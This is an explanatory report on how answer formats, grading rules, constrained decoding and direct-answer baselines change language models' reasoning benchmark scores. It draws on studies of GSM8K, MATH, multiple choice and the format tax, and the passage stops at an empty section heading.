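# How answer formats and grading rules affect reasoning benchmark scores

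## How a written solution becomes a score

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, or with tests that a right answer must pass. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, a program that generates text, solves problems that take several steps. The score is usually the percentage of problems the model gets right. GSM8K, for example, is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, printed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. The reference answer, the one in the benchmark's key, is 72. The test portion has 1,319 problems, so each is worth just under 0.08 of a percentage point.

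Models usually write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer, and this can change their scores a lot. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when trained to write full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that models of the time did worse on MATH, their set of 12,500 competition problems, when they wrote out steps before answering. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) later raised a larger model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%, mainly by starting its reply with "Let's think step by step".

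The working also makes the reply harder to mark. A full solution to the clips problem contains 48, 2, 24 and 72, some of them more than once, and the grader has to identify which one is the answer.

### From prompt to percentage

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on running such models, draws the scoring path as a chain from the prompt to the generated text, the extractor, the normalised answer and finally the score. For example, a problem might ask for the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which is 1/2.

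The prompt contains the problem and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. The model then generates a solution, which might list the four equally likely outcomes of two coin tosses, note that two of them have exactly one head, and end with a line that gives the result. An extractor, which can be a short program or another language model, copies the final answer from that text. Normalisation then removes differences of notation that should not matter, such as stray spaces or the comma in 1,000. Next, either an answer checker, which is a program that applies fixed rules, or a language model acting as a judge compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect. The score is the share of problems marked correct.

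Each of these steps requires a choice, and Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* that each choice brings its own way of going wrong. Even averaging the results requires deciding how to treat replies with no extractable answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, and the extractor finds 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and no readable answer in the other 10 replies. Counting those 10 as wrong gives a score of 70%. Excluding them gives 70 out of 90, or 78%. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes such replies.

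### Four correct replies to one problem

In this report, "grader" means everything that turns a response into a verdict. It may be an extractor and an answer checker, a model judge, or, for responses that are computer programs, a test suite.

Suppose four models all solve the coin problem again. Their replies end with `\boxed{1/2}`, `0.5`, `The answer is one half.` and `1/2.` with a full stop. (`\boxed` is a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, that draws a box around its contents.) Three simple graders mark the replies.

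The exact-string grader takes the text inside the box, or the whole ending if there is no box, and compares it character by character with "1/2". The numeric grader extracts the same text, removes a closing full stop, converts the rest to a number and accepts it if it is within a millionth of 0.5. The model judge receives the problem, the reply and the reference answer, and marks the reply correct or incorrect.

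| Reply (all correct) | Exact string | Numeric comparison | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{1/2}` | correct | correct | correct |
| `0.5` | incorrect | correct | correct |
| `The answer is one half.` | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| `1/2.` | incorrect | correct | correct |

*Illustration only. The last column shows what a competent judge should decide.*

If one model had written all four replies to four such problems, it would score 25%, 75% or 100% for the same mathematics.

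The numeric grader accepts three answers, one of them only because it strips the full stop, which real checkers do not always do. Xin tested Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, in two configurations, and both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` (the LaTeX form of the fraction) when a full stop followed it. The judge's column is optimistic, because a judge is itself a language model and can misread or misreason. That is presumably why a judging prompt from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, states that 1/2, 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}` are equivalent. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, describe a judge rejecting a correct answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction was simplified.

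### False rejection and false acceptance

Every "incorrect" in the table is a false rejection, a correct response that the grader marks wrong. The opposite error is a false acceptance, a wrong response that the grader marks correct. Kojima and colleagues describe an extraction rule that could produce one. If a model's final statement is "probably 375 and 376", their program takes only the first number. If the key is 375, the response gets full credit even though it gives two answers.

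The false rejection rate is the share of correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that it marks correct. Because these rates have different denominators, both can differ from the overall error rate. In an audit reported in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the automatic checker disagreed with the known labels in 9 of 1,200 cases, or 0.75%. It rejected 6 of 400 valid outputs (1.5%) and accepted 3 of 800 invalid ones (0.38%). In all six false rejections, the output described the right geometric surface but divided it into a different mesh, much as 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number written differently.

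Many papers call the grader a "verifier" and its two errors "false negatives" and "false positives". Gupta and Joshi (2026) use these terms in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, but caution that both errors presuppose a decision about what the benchmark should reward. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Accepting such a solution is a false positive only if the benchmark is meant to reward valid reasoning, not just a right final answer. Most benchmarks with an answer key grade only the final answer, and unless stated otherwise, "correct" here means that the final answer is right.

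### Where the conventions came from

GSM8K avoided most of these difficulties by design. Surge AI, the data company that recruited people to write the problems, has published OpenAI's instructions to them. Every answer had to be a single integer, and any units had to appear in the question, as in "How much money, in dollars, does Robert have?" Each worked solution in the data ends with a separate line containing four hash signs and the result, such as "#### 72". OpenAI's notes on the data, available through Ecosyste.ms' *Grade School Math*, give the rule for extracting the answer, which is to take the number immediately after the hash signs. This suited models that had trained on thousands of solutions in that form. A model without such training, or without examples in its prompt, is unlikely to write "####", and the rule would find nothing in any of the four replies to the coin problem.

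MATH needs more than integer matching because its answers include fractions, roots and polynomials. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the solutions in LaTeX and marked each final answer with the `\boxed{}` command. Their grader normalises the contents of the box and compares them with the key. The key follows fixed rules, such as always giving a probability as a simplified fraction. The grader also accepts some variation from the model, so 0.5 counts as 1/2 and units are optional. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that these rules cover nearly all the ways in which two answers can be equivalent in practice. That may be fair, but the rules help only if the grader finds an answer to compare. Three of the four coin replies have no box, so a grader that looks only inside the box would reject them without checking equivalence.

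Kojima and colleagues put the phrase "the answer is" in the prompt. They had neither trained the models on the task nor shown them any examples, so they could not count on the output to mark the final answer. Instead, they prompted the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second prompt repeated all of that text and added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, in its plainest version "Therefore, the answer is". For arithmetic, a program then took the first number in the completion, which works for whole numbers and decimals but would read 1/2 as 1.

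The wording of the unfinished sentence affected the score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, a model answering without any reasoning scored 12.7% when the sentence was "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it was "The answer is". Guessing would give about 50%, so 12.7% is hard to take as a measure of what the model knew. More likely, many completions had no "yes" or "no" where the program could read it.

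Other researchers prompted models to write the same phrase by including it in worked examples. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), every example ends with fixed wording that contains "The final answer is", and the extractor searches for that wording. The practice continues in *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which instructs models to end in nearly the same words and prints its search pattern. The pattern stops at the first full stop, so, taken literally, it would extract 0 from "The final answer is 0.5".

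The conventions are also no longer tied to the benchmarks that introduced them. EvalScope, a current evaluation tool, asks for the final answer to GSM8K problems in `\boxed{}`, although the dataset still marks answers with hash signs. Two laboratories can therefore both report "GSM8K accuracy" after requesting different answer formats and searching for different marks. Ballon and colleagues describe GSM8K and MATH as saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the top to be distinguished, but newer benchmarks have adopted their scoring methods.

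Benchmarks began using language models as judges for answers that such rules could not compare. The answer to an Olympiad problem may be a general formula, and two correct formulas can look very different. Ballon and colleagues show one problem where the answer key contains a long sum and the model's answer is a single short expression. Confirming that the two are equal took two mathematicians, with help from several language models. Language models are also used to extract answers from written solutions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses one for this because reasoning models often don't follow the format requested in the prompt.

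### What a gap between two scores can mean

Let *a* be the share of responses that really are correct, *r* the grader's false rejection rate and *f* its false acceptance rate. The score that comes out is

score = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term counts the correct responses that the checker accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones it accepts. Their sum can be rearranged as *f* + (1 − *r* − *f*)*a*, which follows from Gupta and Joshi's model of checker errors. If *r* and *f* are the same for two models and add up to less than 1, the errors shrink the gap between the models' scores without reversing it. With *r* at 10% and *f* at 2%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.8.

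The assumption that both models face the same grading error rates can fail. In the coin example, the verdict depended on notation, and models differ in the notation they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A solves 80% of the problems but often writes its answers in words and decimals, so the grader rejects 15% of its correct responses. Model B solves 75%, puts every answer in a box, and loses only 1% of its correct responses. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, A scores 68% and B scores 74%, so B ranks higher even though A solves more problems.

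Verma applied three extraction rules to the same GSM8K responses and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. Ballon and colleagues found that replacing one judge with another changed the ranking of five leading models. Published comparisons can still be right, since some gaps are far too wide for any plausible grading error to explain. But benchmark scores alone don't show when a difference in scores reflects a difference in reasoning.

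## Choosing the form the answer must take

An evaluator can ask for the answer to the coin problem as a lettered option from a list, a fraction in a box, a sentence, or a field in a JSON object. (JSON is a data notation that puts a name beside each value, as in `{"answer": "1/2"}`. XML does this with tags.) Some of these formats are much easier to grade than others, and some make the problem itself easier or harder.

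| Answer format | A correct reply | What the grader has to do | What else can move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | `C` | Compare two letters | Guessing, elimination, clues in the options |
| Integer | `3`, if the question asks for numerator plus denominator | Compare two numbers | Only some problems can have whole-number answers |
| Boxed expression | `\boxed{1/2}` | Decide whether two expressions are equal | Whether the model uses the box |
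| Free text | `The chance is one half.` | Decide whether two statements mean the same | Vague replies, or several answers in one reply |
| JSON or XML | `{"answer": "1/2"}` | Read one field, then compare as above | Worse reasoning inside the required structure |

Integer answers are a good compromise where the subject allows them. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds and a very simple checker can grade them. Most subjects outside mathematics don't allow this, and programs and puzzles need their own output rules.

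### Guessing and elimination

If a model solves a share *k* of the problems and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A model that solves 60% of the problems will score 70% on average with four options and 64% with ten. If it can also rule out two of the four options on the problems it can't solve, it will average 80%.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 questions about the news, once with five answer options and once with none. The models got 86.9% right with the options and 70% to 71% without. Random guessing on the questions they couldn't answer would have raised their score only to about 77%, so the options must also have helped in some other way, for example by letting the models recognise an answer they could not produce. These were questions of fact, so the gap may be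 different for mathematics.

In calculation questions, the options also let a model check its result. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the total entropy change when nitrogen expands. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which was not among the ten options, so it chose the closest, 3.2. The answer in the key is 0, so the guess was wrong. But a model that makes a small error can gain a mark by choosing the closest option, and a model whose result is not listed has reason to redo the calculation.

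When a model sees the answer options can affect its score. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When the models could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text performance. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did in free text. An evaluator who has to use multiple choice can therefore show the question first, let the model reason, and then reveal the options.

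Adding options makes a correct guess less likely, but the effect on scores varies. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on a sample of GSM8K problems, but every model's accuracy changed on a second set of reasoning tasks. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) raised the number of options to 100 and found gaps between models that score similarly high on ordinary tests.

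Evaluators can also change the scoring rule. School examiners sometimes give credit for eliminating wrong options or for leaving a question blank instead of guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six such schemes on 31 models, and the schemes changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. GPT-5 rarely abstained, while weaker open models often did. Scores under such a scheme partly reflect how willing a model is to answer, which the evaluator may not want to measure.

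### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues also tested how well a model could pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to do this without seeing the question, and then tested it on items that were not in its training set.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
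| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It raises the number of options from four to ten, and a language model wrote the additional wrong ones. The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though the extra options should have made the test harder to game. In one biology question, the right option is a long list of cell parts and the other nine are short.

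These figures show what a model could exploit if it were trained to do so. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model with the MMLU-Pro options without training it, it scored 23%. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain how models answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. Its accuracy was 34.3% without a prompt to reason step by step and 38.8% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

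### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend an alternative called answer matching. The model receives only the question and answers in its own words. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The response must contain at least as much information as the reference, so a response of "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", and a numerical response must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher is instructed not to assess whether the response is correct, which makes its task easier than that of a judge without a reference, which has to work out the answer itself.

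To compare grading methods, they measured how well each one agreed with the true verdicts. Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure for this. If 70% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. They used Scott's π instead:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the two graders mark an answer correct on average. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The grader that accepts everything gets about −0.18.

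The first test used the hardest problems in MATH, answered by Qwen2.5-7B. The rule-based library Math-Verify supplied the true verdicts.

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the response to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the response to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the response without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
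| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

Most of the gap probably comes from the options, although the comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice. The matchers graded the same responses as Math-Verify, while each multiple-choice answer was a new attempt at the problem, and a model may solve a hard problem once and fail the next time. But such chance differences should favor each format about equally often, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free answer.

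No program can check the answers in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers compared about 800 responses per benchmark with the reference answers by hand. Recent language models given the same matching task, including the small Qwen3-4B, agreed with the two graders about as well as they agreed with each other.

Removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across the models on the GPQA-Diamond questions that worked without them, and the best model scored 60%. Some models also changed rank. On MMLU-Pro, for example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell well down the ranking, while several proprietary chat models rose. But in the test of news questions, the order of the six models stayed the same. Models with similar scores are presumably most likely to swap places.

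Answer matching did not cost more than multiple choice in these tests, because models wrote longer responses when given options. Its main drawback is that many questions don't work in free-response form. Some only make sense with their options ("Which of the following..."), and others have several good answers. Filtering these out removed more than half of the questions, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering, with much less law, history and psychology. A free-response MMLU-Pro is therefore partly a different exam. Chandak and colleagues also did not test models that try to fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. For a task like "draw a graph that contains a cycle", checking for the cycle is easier than comparing the drawing with a reference.

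### How constrained decoding works

JSON makes extraction easy because a program can read the answer from a named field. An evaluator can ask for JSON in the prompt, though the model may not comply, or enforce it through constrained decoding.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding intervenes before the choice:

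1. A program compares the text so far with a grammar or schema, which is a formal description of the permitted outputs.
2. It finds the tokens that could legally come next and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The system picks a token from these and repeats the process until the output is complete.

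The new probability of a permitted token *s* is *p*(*s*)/*Z*, where *p*(*s*) is the model's own probability for *s* and *Z* is the total of these probabilities over all permitted tokens at that step.

Enforcing a schema can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as the coin problem illustrates. Suppose the schema requires the answer to be a JSON number, and the model has finished its reasoning, reached the answer one half, and written `{"answer": `. Suppose it then assigns a probability of 70% to `1` (the start of `1/2`), 20% to `0` (the start of `0.5`), and 10% to a quotation mark. The schema forbids the quotation mark, so `1` rises to 78% and `0` to 22%. If the system picks `1`, the model next assigns 95% to a slash and 5% to the closing brace. JSON numbers can't contain a slash, so the brace rises to 100%. The output is therefore `{"answer": 1}` 78% of the time.

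The mask checked only the next token. If the system had instead weighed complete outputs that fit the schema, `0.5` would have had an 85% probability. Grammar-aligned decoding methods approximate this distribution over complete outputs, because sampling from it exactly is not feasible. Declaring the field as text is a simpler fix here, since it allows both `1/2` and `0.5`.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a constraint cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. The probability of the correct answer is then its original probability divided by the *Z* of each step. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In the example, the probability of `0.5` rises from 20% to 22%.

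But the proof counts only one exact string as correct. If the grader also accepts `1/2`, the unconstrained model was right at least 86% of the time, and the constraint reduced that to 22%. The proof also applies only to constraints on the final answer. If the constraint covers the reasoning too, Nguyen and colleagues say it can help or hurt.

### The format tax

In 2024, Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Much of the later research tried to improve constrained decoding, on the assumption that it caused the drop in accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested that assumption. It defines the format tax as a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in the required format, so a positive tax is a loss of accuracy.

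They tested ten models, six with open weights and four available only through their makers' services. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning problems came from MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They compared three conditions: a prompt that doesn't mention a format, a prompt that requests one, and the same request with constrained decoding. The difference between the first two is the effect of the prompt, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the decoder.

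The open models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when asked to use a format and 55.7% when the format was enforced. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the answers. Most of the loss remained even when the models were shown examples or a description of the format.

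Counting each combination of open model, benchmark, format and decoder setting separately gives 144 comparisons. Of these, 72 showed a statistically significant loss, 4 showed a significant gain, and 68 showed no clear effect. Forty of the losses were on MATH-500, and very few were on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the apparent gains came from poor free-text replies. For instance, when OLMo 3.1 32B answered the logic puzzles in free text, it made a quick guess with no working on 16% of them, and adding a JSON field for reasoning made it write some working.

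When the prompt merely requested a format, three of the four closed models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) scored about as well as in free text, and slightly better on average. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't say what made the newer models robust, because the developers don't publish their training methods.

The tax also depended on the grader. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points when a rule-based program graded the answers, but 6.6 points when a language model judged whether they were equivalent to the key. The program had rejected "10%" where the key was 10, and "864" where the key was 864 in². Such mistakes were more common in structured replies. The judge accepted answers that the program had rejected in 3.3% of free-text replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. About a third of the apparent tax therefore arose because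 the program wrongly rejected structured replies more often than free-text ones.

### Is the prompt or the decoder to blame?

Verma reached the opposite conclusion in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The experiment had the same three conditions, with three open models, 200 GSM8K problems and five runs of each.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
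| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The title is too strong for these numbers. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b still did better with JSON enforced than in free text, so they showed no tax as Lee and colleagues define it. The evidence against the decoder comes mainly from Llama, which lost 25.3 points when the constraint was switched on and which Lee and colleagues did not test. The chapter doesn't describe the schema's fields, which could matter a great deal if they left no room for the model to write out its reasoning.

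Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so its results can be compared across tasks. Requesting JSON raised its score on GSM8K by 4.2 points. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues found that a similar request lowered its score by 9.1 points, and that enforcing the format increased the loss to 15.6 points. School arithmetic may be too easy for this model to show the harm. Some of the gain on GSM8K may also come from the fact that a program can find a number more reliably in a JSON field than in a paragraph.

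Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that difficulty is the main factor, because a format lowers accuracy when a problem already takes most of what the model can do. Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found no significant effect of format on GSM8K. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, Sonnet scored about 89% with or without JSON, but with JSON Haiku fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

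The JSON prompt was more than twenty times as long as the plain one, so Fan added a control, a detailed prompt that called for the same steps in ordinary prose. GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with it, which suggests that the detailed instructions lowered the score by about 9 points and the JSON structure by about 19.

Haiku lost points in Fan's test but gained about a point on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues requested JSON, mostly because the set-ups differed. Fan asked for a long, nested object that restated the problem, listed the known values and verified each step, and allowed only 2,048 tokens. Haiku ran out of space in 49% of its replies. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, its loss shrank to 4.7 points. With a short schema that had a single reasoning field, it lost nothing even at the lower limit. Raising the limit made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini, which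 never ran out of space.

Fan's evidence about the strongest models is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems, which Fan takes as a sign that top models are not immune. But its results changed on only 13 problems, 10 for the worse and 3 for the better, and chance could explain that. Sonnet's apparent immunity is also in doubt. When Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's systems, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same.

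Fan did not test grammar-constrained decoding, so these results can't show whether the prompt or the decoder is at fault. In the most recent of these studies, Nguyen and colleagues tested it with open models and agreed with Lee and colleagues about the prompt. They found that constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same.

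The scoring used by Nguyen and colleagues explains part of that result. They count a reply as wrong if the answer can't be extracted in the expected format, so a constraint raises the score by fixing malformed replies. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even if the format was broken, so fixing the format could add little to the score. Some of the constraints that Nguyen and colleagues used also gave the model information about the answer. For example, one task is to join the last letters of four names, and the schema allowed exactly four letters. Constraints of this kind gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. They are useful in practice, but on a benchmark they act as hints, so every model in a comparison should get the same one.

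| Study | Models | Problems | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open, four closed | MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, ZebraLogic | Credit for a right answer in a broken format; model judge for MATH-500 |
| Verma | Three open | 200 from GSM8K | Accuracy on the final answer |
| Fan | Four closed, plus some tests of Opus 4.7 | School to competition mathematics, logic, academic knowledge | Exact match, with the last number as a fallback |
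| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten open, plus one as extractor | GSM8K, AIME 2026, joining letters | Exact match; no credit if the answer can't be extracted |

The evidence so far suggests that requesting a format causes most of the average loss on hard problems, at least for open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Enforcing the format through the decoder adds little to the average loss but can greatly lower the scores of particular models. Llama is one example, and Lee and colleagues found others. On MATH-500, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points when they requested JSON and 22.8 when they enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points when they requested XML and 59.4 when they enforced it, because it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models may be especially vulnerable because they need to write down partial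 results, and a rigid schema forces these into fields designed for software.

Losses that vary this much from model to model distort comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B scores 39 points below Qwen3-8B on GSM8K when the evaluator enforces JSON, but only 7 points below it when both answer in free text.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

All of these studies except Verma's tested ways of letting the model reason freely before it had to produce the format, and these recovered most of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues had the model solve the problem in one call, with no mention of a format, and then rewrite its answer in the required structure in a second call. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Switching on a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons in a separate block before the visible reply, helped in 43 comparisons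 and hurt in 11.

Fan got a similar result with one prompt that asked the model to think first and format afterwards. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, still below its 89.0% in free text. The worst case was an interface that forced GPT-4o mini to reply with only the arguments of a function call, which left it no room to reason. It scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues use fewer tokens by letting the model write freely until it signals that it has finished, then constraining it to a short JSON answer. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

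The second call can also do more than reformat the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, OLMo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher after the two calls than in free text. Copying an answer into JSON cannot make it more correct, so either the second call supplied a readable answer where the extractor had found none, or the model changed its answer while rewriting. Evaluators who want to grade the original solution should check that the JSON contains the same answer.

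## Setting the reasoning conditions and the length limit

The evaluator also has to decide whether to ask for reasoning, which worked examples to show and how many tokens to allow. Measuring how much the reasoning helped requires a second score obtained without reasoning, which is hard to get.

### Requested and forced direct answers

The gain from chain of thought is a model's accuracy with it minus its accuracy when it answers directly. For a requested direct-answer baseline, the evaluator asks the model for only the final answer but doesn't restrict what it writes. For a forced baseline, the evaluator begins the model's answer for it and cuts the reply off soon afterwards. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer, so the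 model could still reason in the other 16.

They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters in three conditions. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step." The requested baseline asked for the final answer without working. The forced baseline made the same request but started the reply with `\boxed{` and let the model add at most 16 tokens. Each condition ran under 24 prompt templates, drawn at random from a bank with different wordings and separators, and each model's gain is an average over them.

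One MATH-500 problem asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When Qwen3-30B was told to give only the answer, it first explained reciprocals for 84 tokens, then boxed the correct answer, 3/2. When its response already began with an open answer box, it incorrectly wrote 10 × 3/2.

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit of the forced baseline. A language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for at least one step towards the answer that wasn't already in the question. It found such a step in at most 1% of the short answers on the first three benchmarks below.

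| Benchmark | Requested answers that were long | Long answers with a reasoning step | Pairs of models whose order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 20% |
| MATH-500 (numeric answers only) | 43% | 68% | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) | 32% | 44% | 18% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from Wikipedia passages) | 37% | 20% | 21% |

The last column compares every pair of models by how much each gained from chain of thought. Switching from one baseline to the other changed which model gained more in about one pair in five. Random variation between prompts explains only part of this, since two templates under the same baseline gave the same order for 92% to 96% of pairs on the first three benchmarks. Some reversals also involved clear differences between models. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those pairs changed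 order.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate model in the study. On the 398 numeric MATH-500 problems, chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. When asked for the answer alone, it had still written long answers to 79% of the problems. The order of six larger open models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, also changed in 9 of 45 comparisons on the first three benchmarks.

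The wording of the request matters too. When the prompt didn't mention working, almost every GSM8K answer was long, and switching baselines reversed half of the pairs. When the prompt ended with "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long, and switching baselines reversed 16% of the pairs. Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording.

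### Correcting for the share of long answers

Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, *F* its forced accuracy and *w* its share of long requested answers. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*. Subtracting this from *C* gives the gain over the requested baseline:

gain = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

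For Qwen4-Max this comes to 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction doesn't require an answer key, because *w* depends only on the lengths of the replies. On MATH-500, the uncorrected forced gains ordered 84 of 406 pairs differently from the requested gains. The correction reduced that number to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The formula's assumption is rough. On the MATH-500 problems that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, forced answers 17.7% and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. The long answers were therefore less accurate than chain-of-thought answers, but closer to them than to forced answers.

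On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction worked only with a lenient scorer that accepted right answers outside the box. Many short requested answers had no box, so the strict scorer rejected them, and *w* can't correct for that. Such false rejections can inflate a gain. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B, one of the larger models, usually wrote the bare number, and its gain over the requested baseline was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with lenient scoring.

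The correction failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had held back as a test. Many answers there are long names, so a reply could exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens didn't help, because the higher threshold missed 87% of the answers that did contain reasoning. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points over the forced baseline, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. The corrected gains misordered 88 pairs, compared with 84 without the correction.

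The forced baseline doesn't purely measure ability without reasoning either. When asked for the answer alone on MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B rarely wrote working and scored 36.2%, but it scored 50.7% when its reply began with an open box. Ariel and colleagues suggest using the baseline that matches how people will run the model. Suppose a team can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and picks them by their gains over the forced baseline, but then deploys the rest with a plain request for the answer. On MATH-500, each chosen model would gain 13 points less on average than if the team had picked by gains over the requested baseline. A team that doesn't know how it will deploy its models can split its trial questions between the two baselines.

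### Switching the thinking mode off

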